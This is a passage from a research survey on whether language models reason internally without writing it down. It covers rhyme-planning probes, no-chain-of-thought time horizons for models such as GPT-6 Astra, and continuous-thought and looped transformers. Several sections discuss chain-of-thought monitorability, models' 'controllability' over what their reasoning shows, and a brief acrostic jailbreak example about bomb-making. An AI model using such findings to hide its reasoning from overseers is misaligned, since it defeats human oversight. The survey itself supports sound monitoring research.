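W and b are learned weights, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the vector contains information about the variable, but the network may not use it. For example, suppose h is (r, r), two copies of the same number, and the later layers use only the first. A probe could read r perfectly from the second copy, but changing that copy would never change the output.

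*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found this kind of difference in rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme from activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. These probes did much better than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the rhyme signal was stronger in larger models. The probe results alone might suggest that large models generally choose their rhymes in advance.

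Then Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem that had a different rhyme, a technique called activation patching. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, although the probes had worked on them too. Their rhymes changed when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. These models evidently used the information at that word when producing the rhyme, not the copy at the line break.

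Circuit studies suggest the same. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen traced couplets in larger Qwen3 models and found little planning at the start of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of that line caused the model to attend back to the end of the first. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar and colleagues found a feature for words like "night" in Gemma2 9B that was also active at the line break, but a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active there.

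Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Activating features for a rhyme word at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme. Jacopin found the features by looking at which words they promote, a method that could miss a plan stored in another form. Replacing all the activations at the line break doesn't depend on features, but the new rhyme still appeared in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Because these models are far smaller than Haiku, Jacopin regards the findings as limiting how far the Haiku result generalises, not as refuting it.

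Interventions can also be misleading. Jacopin found that randomly chosen features also had the most effect at the last token before the output, where their path to it is shortest, so a large effect there doesn't show that the model normally chooses its word at that point. The Haiku evidence is better because the features were active at the line break without any intervention, and changing them there altered a word several tokens later. This establishes that the model plans on some poems, but not that language models plan their rhymes in general.

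### Inference in the middle layers

Several findings suggest that models do much of their abstract work in the middle layers. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained a probe to recognise patterns in sequences made from one set of words, then tested it on sequences made from the other. The probe was most accurate when given what the middle layers added to the activations. In the same layers, it became harder to identify the word the model was processing.

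Zhang and colleagues also scored each attention head, one of the parallel attention computations in a layer, by whether it mostly combined information or passed it on. They based the scores on how the sizes of the heads' outputs varied together while the model solved word problems. In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, removing combining heads reduced accuracy most, removing random heads reduced it less, and removing heads that passed information on had the weakest effect.

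The removals provide stronger evidence than probing alone would. But the size of a head's output doesn't show what the output contains, and scoring the feed-forward networks alone placed the most combination somewhat later in the network. Recognising ABBA also requires only noticing which words repeat. The experiments locate a kind of abstraction that many inferences may depend on, but they don't trace an argument from premise to conclusion.

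Lindsey and colleagues found causal evidence of abstraction in the same region. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active in the middle of the network, while the first and last layers depended more on the language. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used, though the new features had to be six times as active as normal. So at least this operation works on a representation that several languages share, not on words silently formed in one of them.

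### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Their results show that hidden inference happens, but not how common it is.

Even a successful graph is incomplete. The error terms have no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be traced back any further. The graph also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't show why the model moved information from one place to another. For example, when the model correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features at that option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Researchers have since extended the method to cover attention.

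The transcoder might also reproduce the network's outputs through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes in the substitute and in the real model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over more layers. This is a particular problem for multi-step reasoning, because longer inferences pass through more layers.

The account of addition may also be incomplete. Researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reviewed the method after several groups had reproduced it. They point to evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. A transcoder can break such a shape into many separate features, which would look like entries in a lookup table. The graph for 36 + 59 might therefore record one calculation correctly and still miss the general method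 behind it. The swap from Texas to California is less vulnerable to these problems because it changed the real model's answer in a specific way that the experimenters had predicted.

### From two steps to long chains

A model can easily take the two steps from Dallas to Austin in one forward pass. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, and tracing the computation behind all of them is currently impractical. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the Haiku research, reports that it took hours of human work to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

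Researchers have started to apply circuit tracing to chains of thought, one part at a time. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each written step to help check whether the step is correct. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in each sentence and looks for mismatches between the circuit and the text. These graphs can show how the network produced a step, but each takes the preceding text as input, so it can't show that the model would have reached that step without writing out the earlier ones.

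*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with its base model. Its graphs contain only features that capture the difference between the two. They could show what the extra training changed, but they would omit any inference that both models perform in the same way.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) records the activations at the end of each sentence across a whole chain of thought. It models them as if the network were in one of a few hidden states, each lasting for some time and governing how the activations change. Such a state would be a good candidate for the hidden path in H1. Showing that the model uses it would again require changing the state and checking whether the reasoning changed.

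In one of the Haiku examples, the model had to write out a request for bomb-making instructions before its network recognised it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that asked the model to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. The graph showed separate operations that each promoted part of the word, but nothing that combined them into the idea of a bomb. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to comply. Features for making a bomb became active only after it had written "To make a bomb", and it refused after finishing the sentence.

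The number of layers in a model also limits its hidden reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues cite studies in which models got two-step questions wrong because they finished the first step too late. The knowledge they needed for the second step was only in layers they had already passed. Writing down the first result could have prevented these errors.

To show a long inference inside one forward pass, researchers would need a longer version of the Dallas experiment. For the ball and cups, they could look for representations of the ball's place after the second, fourth and sixth swaps in successively later layers, then change one of these representations and check that the later ones and the answer changed to match. A model using the pairing method would fail this test even if it solved the problem without writing out any steps, so researchers would have to look for representations of the combined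 swaps and change those instead.

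## How much models can work out without writing anything down

Claude 3.5 Haiku worked through the two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one forward pass. If models can solve much longer problems this way, neither the written steps nor a surrounding program can account for all of their reasoning. The argument from necessity also depends on how much a model can solve without writing anything down, which researchers call its no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) capability.

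### Forbidding the chain of thought

The basic test is to ask a model questions, tell it to reply with only the answer, and count the correct replies. If an answer is a single token, the model can't write down an intermediate result and feed it back into the bottom layer before answering.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model solved the problem without writing anything down. The model may include some working in its reply, or a commercial system may generate hidden reasoning tokens first, so researchers discard such replies or count them as wrong. The model may also have guessed, or memorised the answer from a text that stated it outright. Guessing and memorisation are harder to detect, and early studies often missed them.

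Even without a chain of thought, a model can write intermediate results into a long answer. The first lines of a computer program, for example, can hold results that the model uses in later lines, so a model that writes a good program has not done all the work in one forward pass.

### Two-step questions

Much of the early work used questions that join two facts. An example in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon, who appears in neither the question nor the answer, is called the "bridge entity".

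Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two steps inside the network. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with Stevie Wonder as the bridge. They tested whether mentioning Wonder indirectly strengthened the network's internal recall of him, and whether stronger recall then made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother. For some kinds of question, they found this path in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, which was also the only one that improved with model size.

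A later study removed the shortcuts. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. The intended route goes through 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, and the United States is a common answer to questions about countries, so a model could be right without thinking of 1984 at all. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. They also gave each model the question with the subject removed, as in "In the year the person was born". If the model still got the answer, they threw the question out for that model. Finally, they counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately:

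latent composability = (two-step questions answered correctly) / (two-step questions for which the model knows both facts)

These precautions mattered a great deal. On a comparable set of questions without them, scores were about three times as high. The best of the 41 models did as follows:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
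| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it got 92.8%. The overall scores without writing depend heavily on the mix of questions. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 had a year as the bridge between the two facts and only 166 had a country, so a different mix would have given a very different total. The table still shows that a model can know two facts and combine them easily in writing, yet usually fail to combine them without writing.

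Yang and colleagues suspect that models did better when the bridge entity was a country because they see facts about a country together more often during training. They also looked at the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open model, at the end of phrases such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", and found signs of the bridge entity more often when it was a country. So in many of the failures, the model may never have completed the first step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work on a different failure, in which the network retrieves the bridge correctly but its higher layers often don't use it.

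The clearest success came from OLMo 7B, a weak model with public training data. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that it had never seen the subject and answer of a question in the same training sequence. Among 110 cases where the model knew both facts at some point in training, it answered the two-step question in 13. In 12 of these, it learned the separate facts before the combination. The success rate is low, but the successes are hard to explain without some hidden inference.

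Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported a starker failure in 2024, which they named the "two-hop curse". They trained models on invented facts, so the models could not have seen the answers elsewhere. When the two facts needed for an answer came from separate training documents, the models could combine them in writing but did no better than chance without writing out the steps. They could combine the facts silently if both had appeared in the same document or were in the prompt. The difficulty evidently lay in combining facts the network had learned separately, rather than in two-step inference itself.

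Later models were better at combining facts they had learned separately. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Recent models could answer many of these, and even some that took three steps, without writing anything down first. The low scores of 2024 therefore came from limits of those models, not of transformers in general.

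### Measuring difficulty in human minutes

Counting steps works for chains of facts, but it's often unclear how many steps a mathematics problem has, so researchers measure its length by how long a person needs to solve it. A model's no-CoT (no chain of thought) time horizon is the length of the problems it solves half the time when it must answer without writing out any reasoning first.

To find it, they fit a curve to the model's results:

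p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. Suppose a model solves 8 of 10 problems that take people one minute, and 2 of 10 that take 16 minutes. The curve through both points has b = 1 and h = 4, since 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 16/4) = 0.2. The horizon is therefore 4 minutes, even though the model wasn't tested on any problems of that length. That is how long a person would work, not how long the model thinks.

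Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this to mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the 3.5 minutes is rough. The trend is less sensitive to errors in these estimates, because if every estimate were twice the true time, all the horizons would double but their growth rate would stay the same.

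Greenblatt also found that models did substantially better when the prompt repeated the problem. Repetition gives the network more positions at which to compute, though it adds no information, and the network can use the whole first copy while processing the second.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 37 sets of problems. In 31 of them, the answer was a single token. The instructions told the model not to plan, check or reconsider, and to give the answer "as the very first token of your reply". It complied almost perfectly and produced no hidden reasoning tokens. Some of its scores were:

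| Problems | Correct without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| School-level word problems (GSM1k) | 97% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles on a grid) | 15% |

Astra hardly needs a chain of thought for school-level word problems, where Wei and colleagues had found large gains from using one. It also made no mistakes on a test that required up to ten lookups in a row.

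Scores this high make the horizon difficult to estimate. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were too few long problems to show where it starts to fail. The analysis tried several ways around this:

| Problems included in the fit | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 single-token sets | 2.5 hours |
| The same, without the sets that Astra had saturated | 9.2 minutes |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary sets of 2 to 96 hours, with a score of 0% on each | 18.7 minutes |

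A reader objected that the fitted curve did not predict the failures assumed in the imaginary sets. The reply was that it would be surprising if Astra could silently solve problems that take people days, and that it already fails on many short puzzles. Adding just one imaginary set, of 32-hour problems, gave a median estimate of 1.6 hours. The overall judgement was that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At Greenblatt's rate of doubling, a horizon of 3.5 minutes in December 2025 would have grown to only 7 minutes by September 2026. The two estimates use different problems, but even the low end of Astra's range is above 7 minutes.

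Success falls gradually as problems get longer, rather than stopping at the horizon. In the fit that gave 18.7 minutes, b was only 0.554, which makes the curve very flat. After a correction for guessing, that fit puts Astra's success at 80% on 1.5-minute problems and about 22% on three-hour problems.

This flatness probably comes from mixing very different kinds of work. Estimated separately, Astra's horizon was 15 seconds for KenKen and 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. A person needs a long time to read such a record, but a transformer can process all of it in parallel. A KenKen puzzle is quick to read, but solving it usually means trying a number, following the consequences and going back. Human minutes therefore don't measure serial computation, because half an hour of a person's work may be mostly reading, or recalling things the model can also recall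 without working them out.

Another experiment tested whether extra tokens help even if they contain nothing useful. Ending the prompt with the numbers from 1 to 500 raised Astra's score by 12.4 points on competition mathematics and by 3.7 points on the science questions. But on one test of numerical strategy, ten such tokens lowered the score by about 14 points. Like filler dots, numbers in the prompt can add only parallel computation. This evidently helped on the mathematics problems, though the rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried with much weaker models did not help.

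The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has reached similar conclusions. It put the horizon at 30 minutes on mathematics alone, according to the same analysis. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute had warned in May that people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems in ways like this. In the technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

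### Better predictors do more in silence

Astra has had much training beyond text prediction, so its scores don't show what prediction alone contributes. A base model's perplexity is more useful here because it measures only how well the model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Companies often report the logarithm of perplexity, called "loss", which ranks models in the same order.

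Models probably do more silent reasoning as they get better at prediction, because people often write down a result and leave out the working. A textbook may give the answer to an exercise on its last page, and a news report may state a percentage without the division. A network that can work out the result in its activations will predict these tokens better, so training on prediction directly rewards silent reasoning.

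The effect on perplexity can be tiny, however. Suppose one token in a thousand is a result of this kind, and a model learns to give the correct result a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. Averaged over a thousand tokens, the drop is 0.0022, which would lower a perplexity of 10 to about 9.98. A model could gain as much by getting better at predicting commas. Researchers therefore can't tell from a single perplexity score how much hidden reasoning a model does, and have to measure the connection across many models.

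OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied how initial training on text, network architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect both how well models reason without a chain of thought and their "controllability", meaning how well they can control what their chain of thought shows. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and some changes to the architecture improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability instead.

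OpenAI concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. It also called both measures imperfect proxies. A high no-CoT score shows that a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, but the model may still write out and use every step. Its chain of thought would then be just as easy to read as before.

On December 5, draganover (2026) collected further evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The post argues that improvements in perplexity "consistently lead to increases" in no-CoT ability, and urges all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026) gives some of the figures, which should be treated with some caution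 because Barlark is a satirical site written by an AI system with little human supervision. It reports that one of OpenAI's internal models has an estimated horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50), which would reach an hour in 2027 if the trend continued.

According to Barlark, the post also checked the relationship on 25 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This check is valuable because outsiders can measure these models' perplexity and prevent them from writing a chain of thought, which is not always possible with commercial systems. The post excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of samples. For the remaining Claude models, it marked any sample with reasoning as wrong.

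A strong correlation would not prove that lower perplexity causes better silent reasoning. Newer base models are often larger, with more layers and more training text, and each of these differences could improve both prediction and silent reasoning. Extra layers are an especially plausible common cause because they let a network take more steps before it writes a token. Architecture can also matter apart from perplexity. For example, GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped transformer, does better without writing than its perplexity would suggest.

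The same improvements that make a network better at predicting text tend to make it better at solving problems without writing out steps. Even if the two gains merely share a cause, this is a problem for the idea that reasoning is something added on top of a predictor. If it were, a better base model should predict prose more accurately without getting better at multi-step problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. The weights may still contain distinct machinery for reasoning, but if they do, training on prediction seems to have built at least some of it.

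### How much writing adds

Models can solve far longer problems when they are allowed to write. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Greenblatt's estimate for the same model without a chain of thought was 3.5 minutes, roughly 80 times shorter. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Greenblatt tested mathematics and METR let the model run code and see the results. The two-step test is a fairer comparison because the model and the questions stayed the same, and there writing raised GPT-4o's score from 7.6% to 92.8%.

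Perplexity does not reflect most of this gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's published figures as showing that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mainly through further training and the move to reasoning models. Perplexity began to fall sharply again only with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz warns that different ways of dividing text into tokens can distort such comparisons, and that OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text. But if perplexity really did stay almost flat, better prediction can explain little of the progress in those years.

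Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base versions had the same perplexity, meaning they predicted text equally well. Among these models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's general abilities in one number, rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction by the base models. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading commercial models.

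Models can also combine the two abilities. A reader of the Astra analysis pointed out that a model with a no-CoT horizon of 20 minutes can use some of that ability at every token of a long chain. It could write down one result, silently do work that would take a person several minutes, and write down the next. It would still need the text to solve a problem that takes a person five hours, but the text could leave out much more of the reasoning than the chains of earlier models did.

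## Models built to reason in vectors instead of words

A standard language model can send the results of its computation back to its first layer only by writing a token. If reasoning doesn't need language, engineers should be able to remove this step and still get a model that reasons. They have tried two designs. Continuous thought feeds the vector from the network's last layer back in as its next input, while a looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token.

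### Feeding the vector back

An ordinary model draws a token between one forward pass and the next. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves out the token. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the update as

hₜ = F(x, e₁ … eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the question, F is a forward pass, hₜ is the top-layer vector at the last position, and eₜ₊₁ is the input at the next position. The function g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of these vectors, the model returns to drawing tokens to write its answer. GPT-2 small, used in several of these experiments, has 12 layers, so with six vectors a computation can pass through 7 × 12 = 84 layers without being turned into a word.

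If a model gives one next step a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, writing a token commits it to one of them, but the vector hₜ could represent both. Hao and colleagues therefore suggested that Coconut explores several lines of reasoning at once, like a breadth-first search, which follows all the branches of a tree one level at a time.

A Coconut model first learns to write its solutions in words. Training then replaces the written steps with vectors in stages, starting from the beginning of the chain. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the original results with GPT-2. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Coconut answered 34.2% of questions correctly, compared with 42.0% for a model that wrote its steps. On ProsQA, whose questions require following links between made-up categories, Coconut got 96.3% and the model that wrote its steps got 77.7%.

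CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same update but learns it in one stage. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, explain the training. One network serves as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces a fixed number of vectors and then the answer. Besides penalising wrong answers, training penalises the difference between the two just before the answer:

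Σ |h(teacher) − h(student)|, summing over the coordinates of the hidden vectors

Only the student's side is adjusted to reduce this difference. It learns to reach the state that the written steps would have produced.

### Running the layers again

A looped transformer does its extra work before each token. Let u be a block of layers and T the number of loops:

h₀ = the vectors for the text so far

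hₛ₊₁ = u(hₛ), for s = 0 … T − 1

The model computes the next-token distribution from the final vectors, h_T. Some designs also have layers outside the loop, so the effective depth is

fixed layers + T × looped layers

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Ouro-2.6B, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Such models still write ordinary tokens and can write a long chain of thought. In the usual design, each new token starts again at the first layer, so the path of hidden computation can't be longer than the effective depth. With continuous thought, that path gets longer with every vector the model adds.

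### What loops and written steps can each compute

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares the designs by how they would carry out a circuit. A model that writes out its reasoning needs about one token per gate. Continuous thought and looped transformers need only about as many iterations as the circuit's depth, because a wide enough vector can hold the outputs of many gates. The pairing method combines the eight cup swaps in three rounds, with seven combinations in total. A looped transformer could do this in three loops, while a model that wrote one combination per token would need seven tokens.

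With about log n loops, a model can solve every problem in TC1, a class like TC0 except that the circuits' depth may grow with log n. These problems include tracking the ball among the cups, which a model probably can't do with only about log n written tokens. However, the proofs allow a different network for each input length, with wider vectors for longer inputs, so they don't show what one trained model can do.

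Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can also simulate a written chain of thought, one step per loop, if it has spare positions to store the results. Their proof covers chains in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

Written steps have an advantage when the model samples them at random. Xu and Sato show that a model can use randomly sampled chains to estimate quantities such as the number of ways to colour a graph, even where computing the exact number without randomness is intractable. Written chains can also approximately sample from some probability distributions that deterministic latent thought cannot. The advantage comes from the randomness rather than the words, so adding noise to the vectors might provide it too.

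Written chains can also have the advantage of more memory. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, studies loops that carry only a few vectors from one iteration to the next. Eight vectors of 1,000 16-bit numbers hold 128,000 bits, however many times the loop runs. A written chain at 15 bits per token can exceed this after about 8,500 tokens, and it keeps growing. Zhang proves that if the carried memory grows only as a power of log n, such a loop cannot solve the hardest problems in P, even with polynomially many iterations. The proof assumes that some problems in P need more memory than that, which most specialists believe. The result doesn't apply to a standard looped transformer, which keeps a vector for every position in the text.

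A construction from October 2026 trades tokens for loops directly. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of tape. The number of tokens is proportional to

t × s^(1/k) / T

where k is a fixed whole number and T may not grow faster than s^(1/k). Doubling the number of loops halves both the number of tokens and the stretch of text the model has to attend to. Each token records only every T-th state of the simulation. With four loops, a model that tracked the ball this way would write just "2, 1", its places after the fourth and eighth swaps.

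The proof assumes that the input is already stored in the right layers of the cache, and does not show that reading a prompt would put it there. Zhou and Lu also conjecture that this way of working would be hard for models to learn from text, because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on states that never appear in the text.

### Swapping and removing the vectors

A model may have room to reason in its vectors without using them for that. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which they had trained to use five vectors. They gave each model the vectors it had produced for a different question, and did the same with written chains in models trained to write. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy changed as follows:

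| Model | Written steps: own → swapped | Vectors: own → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

The vectors evidently contributed almost nothing to these answers. In another test, Zhang and colleagues shifted the representation of harmful requests so that a probe no longer classed them as harmful. In LLaMA 3 8B, this changed the response as intended 50% of the time when they edited the written steps and 5% of the time when they edited the vectors. The two rates were much closer in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

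They concluded that the vectors are placeholders, but the choice of task favours this result. The models learned to use vectors on logic problems, while a model can answer many MMLU questions from memory.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a Coconut model on questions paired with a passage hinting at the correct answer. The model then answered nearly all questions correctly when the passage hinted at the right answer, 13% with no such passage, and almost none when the passage hinted at a wrong one. They attribute these errors to reasoning in vectors, because the errors rose sharply once training introduced it. But by then the model had also trained more on the hints, and a model trained on the same data with written steps might have learned to rely on them too.

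Aswal and colleagues compared two tasks and added better controls. They trained versions of GPT-2 small with up to six vectors, then removed the vectors at test time. One control used the same staged training as Coconut but replaced the vectors with fixed "pause" tokens, so nothing was fed back. Another used Coconut's vectors but sometimes drew training examples from a different stage.

| Model | Following links: with → without | Arithmetic: with → without |
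|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

Coconut did not need its vectors to follow links, the task on which it had most clearly beaten written steps. The pause-token model did nearly as well, so most of the gain probably came from the staged training. On arithmetic, removing the vectors hurt Coconut far more than removing the pause tokens hurt the pause-token model, which is good evidence that the feedback carried something useful. The model with mixed stages did better on arithmetic without its vectors, but its training had included examples with more written steps, so it may have gone back to writing them.

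Further tests weakened the evidence for breadth-first search. In Coconut, the probability of the concepts that lead to the answer rises from one vector to the next, as it would in such a search, but Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause-token model, which has no feedback that could drive a search. On arithmetic, the intermediate results that researchers had decoded from CODI's vectors were even easier to find in the pause-token model.

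Vectors that a model doesn't need can still affect its answers. On the linking task, Aswal and colleagues amplified the parts of Coconut's vectors that its answers were most sensitive to. Strongly amplifying these parts changed many more answers than amplifying random parts did. They therefore treat a model's use of its vectors as a matter of degree.

### What the vectors compute when a model needs them

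Liang and Pan chose a task in which every intermediate result is known. The model starts with a number x₁ and repeatedly computes

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1, keeping the remainder after division by 50

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the final step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16. A three-layer transformer was trained on this task with CODI and six vectors.

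The intermediate result was readable in all six vectors. To check whether the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input, then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker before the first vector always brought back the correct answer. Restoring the first vector did so about 80% of the time and restoring the second up to about 70%, but restoring any later one never did. When they changed the third input instead, restoring the vectors had no effect, because the model brought in that number separately when it produced the answer. So the vectors held a real step of the calculation, but the model finished that step early and most of the vectors added nothing.

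On three-step problems, the model formed both intermediate results. On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, even when there were 31 steps. Using more vectors, up to 20, didn't reliably produce a longer chain of results.

The model can often ignore the early inputs because many of the multiplications lose information. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so most of what came before no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way, and a run of five that lose none occurs only about 1% of the time. When Liang and Pan divided by 41, a prime, no multiplication lost information. Accuracy fell sharply, and the intermediate results disappeared from the vectors.

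They found the same with a more general task, in which some operations merge several states into one and others only rearrange them. On long problems made entirely of rearrangements, the late intermediate results disappeared too. The ball and cups problem is of this kind. So for CODI, at least in a very small model, the vectors did not provide the long serial computation that written steps are supposed to.

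### Chess before and after reinforcement learning

Written chains became much more useful once reinforcement learning rewarded the ones that worked. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tested whether the same happens with vectors. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to explain chess positions in five written sections and then choose a move, and replaced the first two sections with four vectors. Reinforcement learning rewarded the quality of a move only if the move was legal. It raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none.

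Kshirsagar then changed the contents of the four positions. The model after reinforcement learning scored 58% in this run without any changes:

| Contents of the four positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
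| Padding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The average vector and the noise contain nothing about the board, yet neither reduced the share of legal moves. Using 1,000 positions, Kshirsagar confirmed that after reinforcement learning, removing the vectors did slight harm, while replacing their contents still did none. The improvement therefore came from changes to the weights, not from better use of the vectors.

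This was a weak test of reasoning in vectors, though. The model still wrote three sections in words before choosing a move, and could have worked out what it needed in them. It also matched a chess engine's best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as a random legal move would, so it had not learned any deep calculation for the vectors to hold.

Reinforcement learning of the kind used for R1 is also hard to apply to these models, because it changes the probabilities of tokens and a continuous thought has no token. Kshirsagar cites an earlier attempt on a Coconut-style model that brought no improvement for this reason. When Kshirsagar sampled real tokens at the thought positions so that the training could affect them, the share of legal moves rose only from 44% to 50%.

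### GPT-6 Astra

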